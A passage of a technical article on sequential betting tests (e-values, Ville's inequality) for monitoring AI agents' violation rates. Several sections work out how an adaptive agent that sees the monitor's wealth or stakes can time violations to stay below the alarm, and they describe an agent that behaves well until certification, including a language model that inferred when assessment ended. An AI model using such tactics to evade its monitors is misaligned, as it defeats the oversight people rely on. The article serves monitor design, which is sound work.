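# Can sequential betting tests stay valid when the monitored AI agent adapts to them?

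## How a betting test measures evidence against an agent

A sequential betting test is a statistical procedure for checking a claim about a process while the process is still running. The tester starts with one unit of real or play money and, before each new observation, bets part of it against the claim. The odds are calculated from the claim so that nobody can expect to profit if it is true. If the money still grows a hundredfold, either the tester was very lucky or the claim is false.

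In 2026 several research groups applied such tests to AI systems. An AI agent is software, usually built around a language model, that takes actions on its own, such as making payments, editing files or steering a robot. The test then checks a claimed limit on misbehaviour, for instance that the agent has at most a 5% chance of breaking a security rule in each task. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) applies such a bettor to a system that retrieves documents to answer queries. The bettor fixes its stake before each query, gains when the system misses and loses a little otherwise. *Learn then Bet* (2026), on rules for intervening when agents fail, mentions betting processes that detect strategic deviations among several interacting agents.

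Unlike a coin or a batch of medical data, an agent may react to the test. It might know how the tester bets, or see how much money the tester has, and choose its behaviour accordingly. How reliable the evidence remains then depends on whether the concern is false alarms or missed misconduct.

The central object in a betting test is a gambler's fortune in a fair game, which the French mathematician Jean Ville introduced in his 1939 thesis. Ville wanted to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of probability and had no interest in testing data, as Ramdas and Wang (2025) recount in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk rebuilt probability theory on betting games in books published in 2001 and 2019. In *Testing by betting*, Shafer (2021) proposed that scientists report the result of a bet against a hypothesis instead of a p-value, the usual measure of statistical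 surprise.

### Three players, and the agent's seat

The game has three players: Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005) set it out in *Defensive Forecasting* for outcomes that are either 1 or 0. In each round, Forecaster announces a probability p that the outcome will be 1, and Skeptic chooses a stake s. Reality then announces the outcome y, and Skeptic's wealth changes by s(y − p). Skeptic starts with a wealth of 1 and must choose stakes that cannot push it below zero, whatever the other two do. Every player sees the others' moves as they happen, so Reality knows the stake before announcing the outcome.

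In monitoring, the tester's betting rule plays Skeptic, and the agent usually plays Reality because its behaviour produces the outcomes. In each round, Y = 1 if a violation (an event that counts against the agent) is recorded, and Y = 0 otherwise. A fixed limit, p0, replaces Forecaster and sets the maximum allowed violation rate. Because an agent that violates less often than p0 also respects the limit, Skeptic may bet only that a violation will occur.

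Some agents play the role of Forecaster instead. For example, a coding agent may report a 90% chance that its program will pass a test, with the test result coming from elsewhere. Shafer gives the example of a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, what to forecast. Skeptic starts with $1 and each day buys some payoff at the price implied by the forecaster's probabilities, never risking more than Skeptic's current wealth. If Skeptic has $1,000 after a year or two, that is convincing evidence against the forecaster, even though the forecasts were chosen on a whim. However, a forecaster who sees the betting strategy first can often choose probabilities that stop Skeptic's wealth from growing at all.

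### Nulls, bets and e-values

Statisticians call the claim under test the null. For a monitored agent, the null is that in every round, given everything that has happened before, the chance of a violation is at most p0. An agent that violates only on every twentieth round has an average rate of 5%, but it does not satisfy a null with p0 = 0.05, because its chance of a violation on those rounds is 1. Formally, the null is the set of all probability distributions that keep the chance of a violation in the next round at or below p0 after every possible history.

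A bet assigns a payoff to each possible outcome. No payoff may be negative, and the expected payoff must be at most 1, the price of the bet, under every distribution in the null. The payoff that Skeptic actually receives is an e-value, where the "e" can stand for expectation or for evidence. Skeptic reinvests everything from round to round, so the e-values multiply:

W_t = E_1 × E_2 × … × E_t

Here W_t is Skeptic's wealth after t rounds and E_t is the payoff per unit of wealth in round t.

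A filtration is the growing record of what is known after each round. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) point out in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* that a tester can discard information from this record or add random numbers to it. The tester and the agent can therefore have different filtrations. A stopping time is a rule for ending the test that uses only the record so far. "Stop after the third violation" is a stopping time, but "stop just before the next violation" is not, because it depends on a future round. An e-process is a nonnegative running measure of evidence whose expected value under the null is at most 1 at every stopping time.

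Skeptic's wealth is one e-process. Another is the smallest wealth Skeptic would have if he played a separate game against each distribution in the null. For some very broad nulls, only this second e-process can ever grow, but Skeptic's wealth in a single game can grow when the null is a ceiling on the violation rate. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) studies nulls that allow, after each history, a polytope of probabilities for the next observation (a region with flat sides and finitely many corners). It proves that for any monitor with controlled false alarms, there is a betting monitor with the same control that raises its alarm no later on any sequence of events. The interval from 0 to p0 is such a polytope, so a tester enforcing a limit rate can use a betting monitor without delaying alarms or weakening false-alarm control.

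### Ten rounds by hand

If the limit rate is 0.05 and Skeptic suspects that the true rate is 0.20, the natural bet is the likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability at the suspected rate divided by its probability at the limit rate. A violation multiplies Skeptic's wealth by 0.20/0.05 = 4, and a clean round by 0.80/0.95 = 0.842. The bet is fair because the expected multiplier at the limit rate is 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1. It is equivalent to staking 15.8% of Skeptic's wealth on a violation at odds of 19 to 1.

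Shafer shows the converse, that every fair bet against a single distribution is a likelihood ratio for some alternative. So every such bet implies a guess about how the null hypothesis fails, even if the bettor had none in mind.

Suppose the tester raises the alarm when wealth reaches 100, and the agent violates in rounds 3, 5, 7 and 9. The last column gives the excess, which is the number of violations so far minus 0.05 times the number of rounds.

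| Round | Outcome | Multiplier | Wealth | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 0.842 | 0.84 | −0.05 |
| 2 | clean | 0.842 | 0.71 | −0.10 |
| 3 | violation | 4 | 2.84 | 0.85 |
| 4 | clean | 0.842 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 5 | violation | 4 | 9.55 | 1.75 |
| 6 | clean | 0.842 | 8.05 | 1.70 |
| 7 | violation | 4 | 32.2 | 2.65 |
| 8 | clean | 0.842 | 27.1 | 2.60 |
| 9 | violation | 4 | 108.4 | 3.55 |
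| 10 | clean | 0.842 | 91.3 | 3.50 |

The alarm goes off in round 9, by which point the agent has committed four violations. An agent at the limit rate would average less than half a violation in nine rounds. In round 10 the wealth falls back below the threshold of 100, but the alarm stands because the guarantee is about whether wealth ever reaches the threshold.

With k violations in n rounds, the wealth is 4^k × 0.842^(n−k), so the final wealth depends only on the counts, but the order affects when it crosses 100. Violations in each of the first four rounds would have brought it to 256. If violations occur independently at a rate of 0.20, the logarithm of wealth rises by about 0.14 per round on average, and the alarm takes roughly 33 rounds.

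### Why false alarms stay rare

By Ville's inequality, if the null is true, the chance that Skeptic's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm set at 100 corresponds to an α of 0.01, so an agent that keeps to its limit has at most a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts.

The proof is short. Let r be the actual chance of a violation in the next round, given the past. The expected multiplier in the example is

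4r + 0.842(1 − r) = 1 + 3.158(r − 0.05),

and this is at most 1 whenever r is at most 0.05. So under the null Skeptic cannot expect to be richer after the round than before it. The rate r may change from one round to the next and may depend on anything in the past. Singh (2026) does the corresponding calculation in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, for a test that bets against a high event rate, and likewise needs no independence between rounds.

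Now suppose Skeptic stops betting when wealth reaches 100 or after round n, whichever comes first. Stopping sets all later multipliers to 1, so the expected final wealth is still at most 1. Let A be the probability that wealth reaches 100 by round n. Skeptic ends with at least 100 if it does and at least 0 otherwise, so the expected final wealth is at least 100 × A. Since it is also at most 1, A is at most 0.01. This is true for every n, so the probability that wealth ever reaches 100 in an unlimited run is also at most 0.01.

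The argument requires Skeptic to fix each bet before the outcome and to keep wealth from going negative. It does not require a planned sample size, which is the main advantage over ordinary testing. When the null is true, a p-value computed after a fixed number of observations falls below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. Ramdas and Wang explain that a tester who recomputes it after every observation and stops at the first value below 0.05 is typically certain to reject a true null eventually. In an anonymous survey cited by Ramdas and colleagues, 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. A monitor has to check the evidence after every round, so a test that forbade this would be of little use.

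If a compliant agent commits 5 violations in 100 rounds, exactly the limit rate, Skeptic's wealth in the example drops to about 0.00008. The expected value of 1 comes from a few very lucky sequences in which Skeptic grows rich. Ville's inequality limits how common these sequences can be but cannot rule them out. Shafer counts this as a merit of the betting language, because everyone knows that a long shot sometimes wins, so nobody is likely to mistake a large wealth for proof.

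### Two meanings of "valid"

In the technical literature, a valid monitor is usually one that limits false alarms, whether or not it catches misbehaviour. Kurečka and colleagues call a monitor α-valid if its chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, and they prove that every betting monitor has this property because fair bets alone guarantee it. The designer can choose what the monitor observes, how heavily it bets and how it learns from earlier rounds, and even bad choices don't affect validity. They also warn that betting monitors are not in general good at detection, which here means reaching 1/α when the agent does break its limit.

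In the extreme case, the Skeptic never bets. Its wealth stays at 1, so no agent, compliant or not, ever sets off the alarm.

The bet from the worked example can fail almost as completely, because about eight clean rounds cancel the gain from one violation. Suppose an agent violates every tenth round, which is twice the limit rate. Each block of ten rounds multiplies Skeptic's wealth by 4 × 0.842^9 = 0.85, so after 100 rounds the wealth is 0.20. The excess violations keep accumulating, but the alarm never sounds. If violations instead occur at random at a steady rate, the wealth tends to shrink in the long run when that rate is below about 11%, though a chance cluster of violations may still carry it to 100. The bet fails because it is tuned to a guessed violation rate of 0.20. A fixed bet tuned to one rate can fail to detect a lower rate that is still well above the limit. The usual remedy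 is a mixture bet, which divides the wealth in advance among many guesses.

Skeptic can also miss evidence by betting on the wrong quantity. Kurečka and colleagues use the example of an agent that walks left or right along a line of cells. Under the model being tested, each move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85. But a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55. Both figures lie outside the permitted range, but if the agent goes left and right equally often, the overall success rate is 0.75, in the middle of the range. A monitor that bets only on the overall rate therefore can't detect the discrepancy. A monitor that takes direction into account can bet on success when the agent moves right and on failure when it moves left. Both bets are favourable, so it gains on average, although it loses some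 rounds.

The false-alarm guarantee holds for every betting strategy, but the detection guarantee holds only for a strategy suited to the event. Under this second result, which Vovk and colleagues call universality, for any event to which the forecasts give a probability below ε, some strategy takes Skeptic's wealth above 1/ε whenever the event happens. Each pattern of misconduct therefore has a strategy that would expose it, but Skeptic must commit to a strategy before knowing the pattern.

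Much of the standard theory avoids this problem by assuming that the outcomes follow a fixed alternative distribution. Betting with the likelihood ratio of that alternative to the null then gives Skeptic's wealth the highest expected logarithmic growth. The assumption is sensible for a drug trial but poor for an agent that can study the strategy first and then pick a pattern the strategy handles badly. An adaptive agent, which chooses its behaviour in each round based on past rounds, therefore threatens detection much more directly than it threatens the false-alarm guarantee.

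### What the agent may know

How much an agent can exploit depends on its information, and "the agent knows about the test" can mean several things.

- It may know the rule by which Skeptic turns past outcomes into bets, for example because the tester has published it.
- It may know Skeptic's current wealth. The tester might display it, or the agent might compute it from the rule and the record of outcomes.
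- It may know the next bet before it acts. If the rule involves no chance, this follows from the rule and the record.
- It may know the tester's random draws. A tester can use chance to choose among bets, and an agent that knows the rule but not the draws can then only say how likely each bet is.
- It may know whether a round is scored. A tester who inspects only some of the rounds, or who stops inspecting at some point, leaves the agent to guess which ones count, unless something gives it away.

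Some attacks need very little knowledge of the test. Singh analyses an adversary that behaves well until the tester certifies the system and then begins to cause violations. It has to notice when certification happens, but it doesn't need an announcement or access to the tester's internal statistics and private random draws. In one of Singh's experiments, a language model received only noisy hints about whether the assessment was still going on and inferred the answer well enough to time its interventions.

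When a round begins, the tester already knows the rule, the current wealth and the next bet, so an agent that learns them gains no information beyond the tester's record. But if the agent also knows random draws that the tester has yet to make, it has information that the record lacks. The calculation behind Ville's inequality is then valid only if the agent's chance of a violation stays at or below p0 given those draws as well as the record.

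## Does knowing the bets let an agent cause more false alarms?

An agent that wants to discredit its monitor might try to set off false alarms while staying within its violation limit. If it knows the betting rule and sees Skeptic's wealth, it can save its permitted violations for the rounds in which they increase that wealth most. The probability of a false alarm still stays at or below α, provided that the null limits the chance of a violation in each round given the past and Skeptic fixes each bet before the outcome. This guarantee can fail if the tester uses a different null or decides when to stop using information that the bets left out.

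### The proof for an agent that reacts to the bets

The earlier calculation used the same bet in every round. In general, Skeptic can place a new bet before each round t by picking a number λ_t between 0 and 1/p0. The round then changes Skeptic's wealth by the factor

1 + λ_t(Y_t − p0),

a form that Ramdas and Wang use for testing whether a mean exceeds a given value. With p0 = 0.05, λ_t = 0 means no bet, and λ_t = 3.158 gives the factors of 4 and 0.842 from the worked example. With λ_t = 20 Skeptic stakes everything, so a violation multiplies the wealth by 20 and a clean round ruins him. Any other fair bet against the limit pays no more than one of these, whichever way the round goes.

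The agent follows a policy, a rule that turns everything it knows at the start of the round into a chance r_t of a violation. It may know the past outcomes, the betting rule, the wealth and λ_t itself. The policy keeps to the limit if r_t is at most p0 after every possible history. The expected factor is then

1 + λ_t(r_t − p0) ≤ 1,

because λ_t is never negative and r_t − p0 is never positive. The agent can choose r_t after looking at λ_t, but all it can do with that knowledge is push the expected factor further below 1.

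The earlier proof of Ville's inequality then applies unchanged, starting from any point in the run. If Skeptic's wealth at that point is w and the alarm sounds at 100, no policy within the limit can raise the chance of an alarm above w/100. Skeptic starts with 1, so the chance of an alarm over the whole run is at most 1%.

With the fixed bet of the worked example, knowing the bets does not help an agent cause more false alarms. A violation always leaves Skeptic with more wealth than a clean round does, and more wealth never makes an alarm less likely. The policy within the limit that causes the most false alarms is therefore to violate with probability exactly 0.05 in every round, which an agent can do without seeing the wealth. Even this policy triggers an alarm in only 0.25% to 1% of runs, because the wealth at the moment of an alarm is between 100 and 400, and the average wealth over all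 runs must be 1. If the bettor learns from earlier rounds, an agent could use its early behaviour to influence later bets, but the false alarm rate would still be at most 1%.

An agent watching the wealth can tell when an alarm has become likely. In the worked example, Skeptic's wealth was 32.2 after round 7, and from there an agent within its limit could trigger the alarm with a chance of up to 32.2%. But with such an agent, the wealth reaches 32.2 in at most 3.1% of runs, so the chance of reaching 32.2 and then triggering the alarm is still at most 1% (32.2% of 3.1%).

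This argument does not require the rounds to be independent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses the same argument to certify the reliability of systems built from several AI components. Its null hypothesis is that the system is unreliable, the bettor bets on success in each mission, and a false alarm means certifying an unreliable system. Missions may influence one another, and components may fail together because they share an underlying model. The guarantee still holds as long as the chance of success on each mission, given the past missions, is at or below the limit.

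The false-alarm guarantee also covers the rounds before an agent first breaks its limit. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) freezes the wealth at the first round in which the conditional limit fails. Every bet before that round is fair or worse, and the frozen wealth cannot change afterwards, so Ville's inequality applies to it. If an agent stays within the limit for 300 rounds and then starts to break it, the chance of an alarm during those 300 rounds is still at most α.

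### A limit on the average rate is too weak

The proof depends on the words "given the past". *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* gives a counterexample for a null that omits them. A coin is tossed once before the first mission, and every mission succeeds if it lands heads and fails if it lands tails. Before any outcome is known, each mission has a 1/2 chance of success, which meets a limit of 1/2. Suppose the bettor's wealth starts at 1, grows by half after each success and shrinks by half after each failure. After two missions it is 9/4 or 1/4 with equal chance, an average of 5/4, where fair bets allow at most 1. Eight successes bring it to 25.6, past the threshold of 20 for α = 0.05, so the test issues its certificate with probability 1/2 instead of at most 0.05.

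A monitored agent can do the same with a limit of 5%. Before the first round it makes one random draw, and with a 5% chance it decides to violate every time. Each round, taken alone, has a 5% chance of a violation. Yet four violations in a row bring the wealth in the worked example to 256, so the alarm sounds in 5% of runs, not 1%. Few people would object to that alarm, since the agent is then violating constantly. It counts as false only because the tester set a limit on the average. After the first violation, the chance of another, given the past, is 1, so the agent is correctly classed as in breach under the conditional null.

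### Honest agents change their behaviour

Much of statistics uses a stricter null, that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). For an agent, this means every round has the same chance of a violation, whatever happened before. This null is false for an honest agent that learns from its mistakes, even though the agent never exceeds its limit. The table compares three agents under a limit rate of 0.05.

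| Agent | Average rate at most 5% in each round | Chance given the past at most 5% | i.i.d. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violates with a chance of 3% throughout | yes | yes | yes |
| Starts at 4% and learns its way down to 1% | yes | yes | no |
| Draws once, then violates always (5%) or never (95%) | yes | no | no |

Evidence against the wrong null can become very strong. Suppose the tester's null is "i.i.d. with a rate of at most 0.05". The agent has a 5% chance of violating in each of the first 400 rounds and commits 20 violations, then learns to avoid them and commits none in the next 400. Universal inference, a common method for broad nulls, divides the probability of this record under forecasts the bettor made before each round by the highest probability that any distribution in the null gives it. A bettor who forecast 5% for the first half and 0% for the second would hold evidence of about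 1.4 million to 1. That evidence is sound, because the behaviour did change, but it is not evidence of misconduct. The fixed bet against the conditional limit would have lost almost all its money over the same 800 rounds.

A null that the agent's behaviour is i.i.d., whatever its violation rate, would make an even worse safety test. An agent that violates in every round satisfies this null, and improvement can trigger the alarm. *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (Choe and Ramdas, 2026) simulates ones and zeros with a 50% chance of a one, except for 100 consecutive rounds in which the chance falls to 20%. If the ones are violations, the agent behaves better during those rounds, yet the value of a betting test designed to detect such changes rises to about 10,000 on average.

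They also simulated a sequence in which the chance of a one was 0.5 after a zero and 0.4 after a one, and the evidence from another test of the i.i.d. null grew large. If a one is a slip and the limit rate is 0.5, this sequence would describe a compliant agent that is a little more careful after each slip. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula for how fast the evidence from that test grows. For these two chances, the evidence against the careful agent grows by about 0.5% per round in the long run, doubling roughly every 140 rounds.

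The same paper explains why the conditional null copes with agents that change. An agent might behave in one way for a while and then, depending on what has happened, either continue or switch to a second way. A null is fork-convex if it contains every behaviour that can be built like this from two behaviours already in it. The paper proves that if Skeptic's wealth cannot grow on average under either of two behaviours, it cannot grow on average under any such switch between them. This is because in each round the agent follows one of the two, or a random mixture of both, and none of these gives Skeptic an expected gain.

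The conditional limit is fork-convex, because an agent that switches between compliant policies is still compliant. The i.i.d. null is not fork-convex, and adding every switch to it, along with the limits of ever more switches, produces every possible random sequence of ones and zeros. A single betting game that is fair against all i.i.d. behaviour is therefore fair against everything, and its wealth can never rise. A test with any power against the i.i.d. null has to use the broader kind of e-process, which takes the smallest wealth from many separate games. Ramdas and colleagues point out that such an e-process does not in general stay valid when the agent switches rates. It does stay valid when the agent chooses its rate at random before the first round and then keeps it.

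A tester who expects the agent to react should therefore use a null hypothesis that includes every reaction the tester is willing to tolerate. A null that caps the conditional probability does this.

### Whose past the chance depends on

"Given the past" still doesn't specify whose knowledge of the past is meant. Suppose that before the first round an agent privately marks each future round for a violation with a chance of 0.05, and then follows that list. For a tester who sees only the outcomes, the chance of a violation in the next round is 5% no matter what has happened, but for the agent it is 0 or 1 because the agent knows what is on the list. The null is therefore true conditional on the tester's record but false conditional on the agent's knowledge. The same problem arises without a list if the agent is a deterministic program that can foresee its tasks.

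A null that conditioned on everything the agent knows would forbid any planned violation, however rare. That may be sensible, but it is different from a 5% limit. For a limit on the rate, it is natural to condition on the record that Skeptic uses to place the bets. A limit that holds given a fuller record also holds given only part of it, because the chance given less information is an average of the chances given more. The reverse is not true, as the private list shows.

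The difference matters if the list leaks to Skeptic. He can then stake everything on the marked rounds and nothing on the others. Each violation multiplies his wealth by 20, so the second takes it to 400. If the null hypothesis is about the public record, a false alarm is almost certain. The proof no longer applies because Skeptic's bets now use the list, and given the list, the chance of a violation in a marked round exceeds 5%.

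### Stopping on more than the bettor saw

Extra information can also affect the test through the decision to stop. Suppose Skeptic places the usual bet without knowing the list, but someone who knows it decides when the test ends. That person stops before the first round if it will be clean, and otherwise stops after it. The final wealth is 1 with a 95% chance and 4 with a 5% chance, so it averages 1.15. An e-process can average at most 1 at any stopping time, so the wealth is not an e-process on the record that includes the list, though it is one on Skeptic's record.

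Choe and Ramdas show the same effect without any secret knowledge. They tested the null that a sequence of ones and zeros is i.i.d., using i.i.d. data with a 30% chance of a one each time. One test converted each new observation into a number between 0 and 1 that measures how unusual it is compared with the earlier ones, and bet only on these numbers. This test is valid if the decision to stop depends only on those numbers. They stopped at the first run of five zeros, which can only be identified from the raw data. Over 10,000 runs, the test's wealth at that point averaged 1.39. The wealth of a universal inference test, which is valid even when stopping depends on the raw data, averaged 0.25 at the same stopping time.

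The rule of five zeros is an ordinary kind of stopping rule. Someone who ends a trial after a quiet spell is using much the same rule, and may not realise that the bettor's record was too coarse for it. Coarse records are common. Choe and Ramdas discuss tests that bet on observations in pairs, which permit stopping only after an even number of observations. They also discuss forecasts made several days ahead, where the forecaster commits before the outcomes in between are known.

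The limit on the average wealth at the moment of stopping fails here, but the limit on false alarms survives. Choe and Ramdas prove this in their "lifting lemma". If the wealth on the coarse record has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, then no choice of stopping time can give it more than a 1% chance of being at 100 when the test ends, since it must have reached 100 to be there. This holds even if the person choosing when to stop can see the future. In the example, the person who knows the list can pick a good moment to stop but cannot change the path of the wealth.

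So a monitor that does nothing except sound an alarm when its wealth reaches 100 needs no repair, even if the agent can end the run whenever it chooses. A tester needs the repair to report the final wealth as a measure of evidence or to average it with the wealth from another test.

### Repairing the evidence with an adjuster

The fix is to record the highest wealth reached so far and shrink it by a fixed formula. *Insuring against loss of evidence in game-theoretic probability* (2010) studied such formulas for another purpose, which was to let a bettor keep some credit for a peak after their wealth collapses. Reporting the peak itself exaggerates the evidence, but a bettor who gives up part of the possible gain can insure against losing most of the rest.

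An adjuster is an increasing function A, defined for values from 1 upwards, with

∫ A(y)/y² dy ≤ 1, where y runs from 1 to infinity.

The condition comes from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that the peak is y or more to 1/y under the null. In the worst case, the chance is exactly 1/y at every level, so the peak has density 1/y². The integral is the average of A in that worst case, so the adjusted peak has an average of at most 1 whenever anyone stops, whatever information they use. For the unadjusted peak, A(y) = y and the integral is infinite, so a tester can't report the peak without adjusting it. Choe and Ramdas also prove the converse, that any formula that repairs every e-process in this way must satisfy the condition.

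One simple adjuster is A(y) = √y − 1. The integral of A(y)/y² from 1 to infinity is ∫ y^(−3/2) dy − ∫ y^(−2) dy = 2 − 1 = 1, the largest value allowed for an adjuster. Even so, the adjustment reduces the evidence sharply. For the adjusted evidence to reach 100, √y must be 101, so the wealth must have peaked at 10,201.

Other adjusters reduce strong evidence less. Choe and Ramdas recommend (y − 1 − ln y)/(ln y)² by default. It turns a peak of about 8,100 into 100 and a peak of a million into roughly 5,200, where the square-root formula gives 999. For the run of five zeros, it lowered the average stopped evidence from 1.39 to 0.60. In Choe and Ramdas's simulation with the temporary fall from 50% to 20%, the combined evidence from two tests reached only about 100 when the unadjusted test was near 10,000. But the combined evidence kept its gains after the data returned to normal, while the unadjusted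 wealth declined.

A tester should therefore adjust only when the average matters. Adjusting first and then waiting for the adjusted value to reach 100 would delay the alarm until the peak reached 10,201 instead of 100, and would add no protection beyond what Ville's inequality already provides. Adjusters can also serve as payment schedules that reward an agent or a bettor according to the peak.

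### When the tester adapts as well

Testers also adapt to what they see. A tester whose wealth rises whenever the agent handles payments will probably assign it more payments. This does not cause extra false alarms if the 5% limit applies to every kind of task, because the tester chooses the task and the bet before the outcome, and the chance of a violation given both is still at most 5%. But if the 5% is an average over easy and hard tasks, a tester who assigns more hard ones can cause false alarms even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change.

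Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, works out this problem for null hypotheses more detailed than a single rate. The null hypothesis is that a simulator reproduces a real system, for example that a computer model of a patient's blood sugar matches the patient. The tester can't write down the simulator's probabilities but can run it any number of times. The resulting test, called a Monte Carlo e-process, repeats the same steps each round.

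1. The tester, or some other decision rule, chooses an action, such as a dose or a prompt. The choice may depend on all past data and on the current wealth.
2. The real system produces an outcome under that action. The tester runs the simulator M times under the same action, starting from the system's current state.
3. A scoring formula, fixed before the outcome, gives each of the M + 1 outcomes a positive score. A high score means "looks real".
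4. Wealth changes by M + 1 times the real outcome's share of the total score.

If four simulations score 1, 1, 1 and 2 and the real outcome scores 3, the real outcome's share of the total is 3/8, and the factor is 5 × 3/8 = 1.875. If the simulator is right, the real outcome is drawn in the same way as the simulated ones, so all five shares have the same average. Since the shares add up to 1, each averages 1/5, and the expected factor is 5 × 1/5 = 1 for any scoring formula.

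Bortolato's Theorem 1 turns this into a guarantee for the whole run. If the simulations are independent draws from the current state under the action taken, and the score is fixed in advance, the chance that wealth ever reaches 1/α under the null is at most α. This bound holds for any rule for choosing actions, any method of learning the score and any number of simulations. One simulation per round is enough for validity, but it roughly halves the growth of wealth when departures from the simulator are small. Sixteen simulations preserve about 94% of the growth.

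Even with a perfect simulator, the test fails if the simulations aren't run under the action actually taken. Suppose an agent violates on 1% of easy tasks and 9% of hard ones, and the simulator gets both figures right. The tester sends only hard tasks but runs the simulator on an even mix, where the rate is 5%. A bettor who scores outcomes by how much more likely they are at 9% than at 5% multiplies the wealth by 1.8 after each violation and by 0.958 after each clean round. With many simulations per round, the expected factor is 0.09 × 1.8 + 0.91 × 0.958 = 1.034, and the wealth reaches 100 after about 335 rounds.

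Bortolato shows that, in general, the expected factor for the best such score tends to 1 + χ², where χ² is a standard measure of the distance between the outcomes under the chosen action and those that the simulator produced. A slightly inaccurate simulator can raise the error rate of a one-time test only slightly, but in a sequential test the same small bias compounds every round, so any discrepancy that a score can exploit eventually causes a false alarm.

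Simulations support this. In one experiment, a rule chose repeatedly among three options and came to favour whichever had given the best rewards, while the monitor checked a correct simulator at α = 0.05. False alarms occurred in 2.8% of 400 runs when the simulator was run on the chosen option, and in all runs when it was run on random options. Conditioning on the state matters as much. In simulated trials of insulin dosing, participants moved between treatments and took their medical history with them. False alarms occurred in 2% of trials when the simulator started from each participant's current state, and in 95% when it ignored the history.

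Poor learning, by contrast, did not raise the false-alarm rate of a test that compared the real outcome's score with the scores of fresh simulations. In another experiment, Bortolato deliberately overfitted a classifier trained to tell real outcomes from simulated ones. The test gave false alarms in 3% of runs, whereas betting directly with the classifier's estimated likelihood ratios gave them in 59%, because noise in the estimates made those bets favourable on average. Overfitting did make the test less sensitive, as it caught a real discrepancy in 84% of runs, against 99% with a better-trained classifier. Bortolato also used the method to audit a language model with adaptively chosen prompts.

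The freedom to choose actions limits what the test can detect. The null concerns only the actions that someone takes, so a simulator could be badly wrong about a dose that no patient receives or a task that nobody assigns, and the wealth would not reflect the error.

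## How much misconduct an agent that sees the wealth can hide

An agent that wants to exceed its violation limit undetected has to keep Skeptic's wealth below 1/α. The excess violations it can hide may grow in proportion to the length of the run if Skeptic uses a fixed bet, but little faster than the square root of the length if Skeptic uses a mixture bet. This holds for the mixture bet even if the agent knows the betting rule and sees the wealth before every round. No test can reliably detect an excess much smaller than the mixture bet allows.

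The examples below again use a limit rate of 0.05 and an alarm at 100, and all logarithms are natural.

### Where a fixed bet stops growing

A fixed bet tuned to a violation rate r multiplies wealth by r/p0 after a violation and by (1 − r)/(1 − p0) after a clean round. On the logarithmic scale a violation adds b = log(r/p0) and a clean round subtracts a = log((1 − p0)/(1 − r)). If violations come at a rate q, the logarithm of wealth changes by qb − (1 − q)a per round on average, which is negative whenever

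q < a/(a + b).

This threshold, the bet's escape rate, always lies between p0 and r. For a bet tuned to 50%, a is 0.642 and b is 2.303, so the escape rate is about 0.22. An agent that violates in 20% of rounds, four times the limit, therefore reduces this Skeptic's log wealth on average.

| Bet tuned to | A violation multiplies wealth by | A clean round multiplies it by | Violations in a row to reach 100 | Escape rate |
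|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.2 | 0.989 | 26 | 5.5% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.947 | 7 | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4 | 0.842 | 4 | 11.0% |
| 50% | 10 | 0.526 | 2 | 21.8% |

Timid bets have low escape rates, roughly halfway between p0 and r when r is close to p0, but they are slow to raise an alarm. The bet tuned to 6% would not raise one even after 25 violations in a row.

An agent that violates at random in 20% of rounds can still be caught by the bet tuned to 50%, because a chance cluster of violations can raise Skeptic's wealth to 100. Singh bounds the probability of this by α^θ, where θ is the positive solution of q·e^(θb) + (1 − q)·e^(−θa) = 1. Here θ is about 0.073 and the bound is 71%. So the alarm never sounds in at least 29% of runs, and in those runs the excess grows by about 15 every 100 rounds for as long as the run lasts.

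An agent that sees the wealth can time its violations to avoid an alarm. Since a violation multiplies the wealth by 10, the agent violates whenever the wealth is below 10 and behaves otherwise. Its first violation brings the wealth to 10, a clean round lowers it to 5.3, and the next violation raises it to 52.6. Three clean rounds later the wealth is 7.7 and the agent can violate again. After 1,000 rounds it has committed 219 violations, an excess of 169, without triggering an alarm. After a million rounds the excess is about 168,000. Seeing the wealth hardly raises the rate at which this agent can misbehave, but it removes the risk of an alarm.

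### Violating when the stake is small

Varying the stake from round to round gives the agent another way to hide misconduct, because a violation adds little to Skeptic's wealth when he has bet little on that round. Suppose Skeptic places the bet tuned to 50% in odd rounds and bets nothing in even rounds. An agent that knows this violates in every even round and complies in every odd one. After 100 rounds it has an excess of 45, and Skeptic has only about 10^−14 of his starting wealth left. If he had placed the same bet in every round, that record would have multiplied his wealth by 10^36.

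Nobody would publish a rule that crude, but there are also good reasons to vary the stake with wealth. *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas, 2026) gives a betting rule for a run of known length. The stake depends on p, the current wealth as a fraction of the alarm threshold, through the formula φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/p, where φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of the normal distribution. The rule stakes a smaller fraction of the wealth near the threshold to protect what the bettor has already won. With the same time left and the same estimated variance, that fraction is 99 times as large when p is 1% as when p is 99%.

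For independent, identically distributed data, this strategy yields confidence intervals as narrow, in the limit, as those of the central limit theorem. The false-alarm guarantee holds without independence, but the efficiency result does not cover that case, and an agent that sees the stake could commit its violations only when the wealth is just below the threshold. Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas also combine their strategy with a mixture of constant bets, for a different purpose. The combination would help here too, because a Skeptic who keeps half his money in the mixture always has at least half the wealth he would have had from the mixture alone.

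### Keeping up with the best constant bet

The protection that a mixture offers has a name in the theory of online learning, where no one assumes that the data are random. Agrawal and Ramdas (2026), in *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data*, define a bettor's regret after n rounds as

R_n = log W*_n − log W_n,

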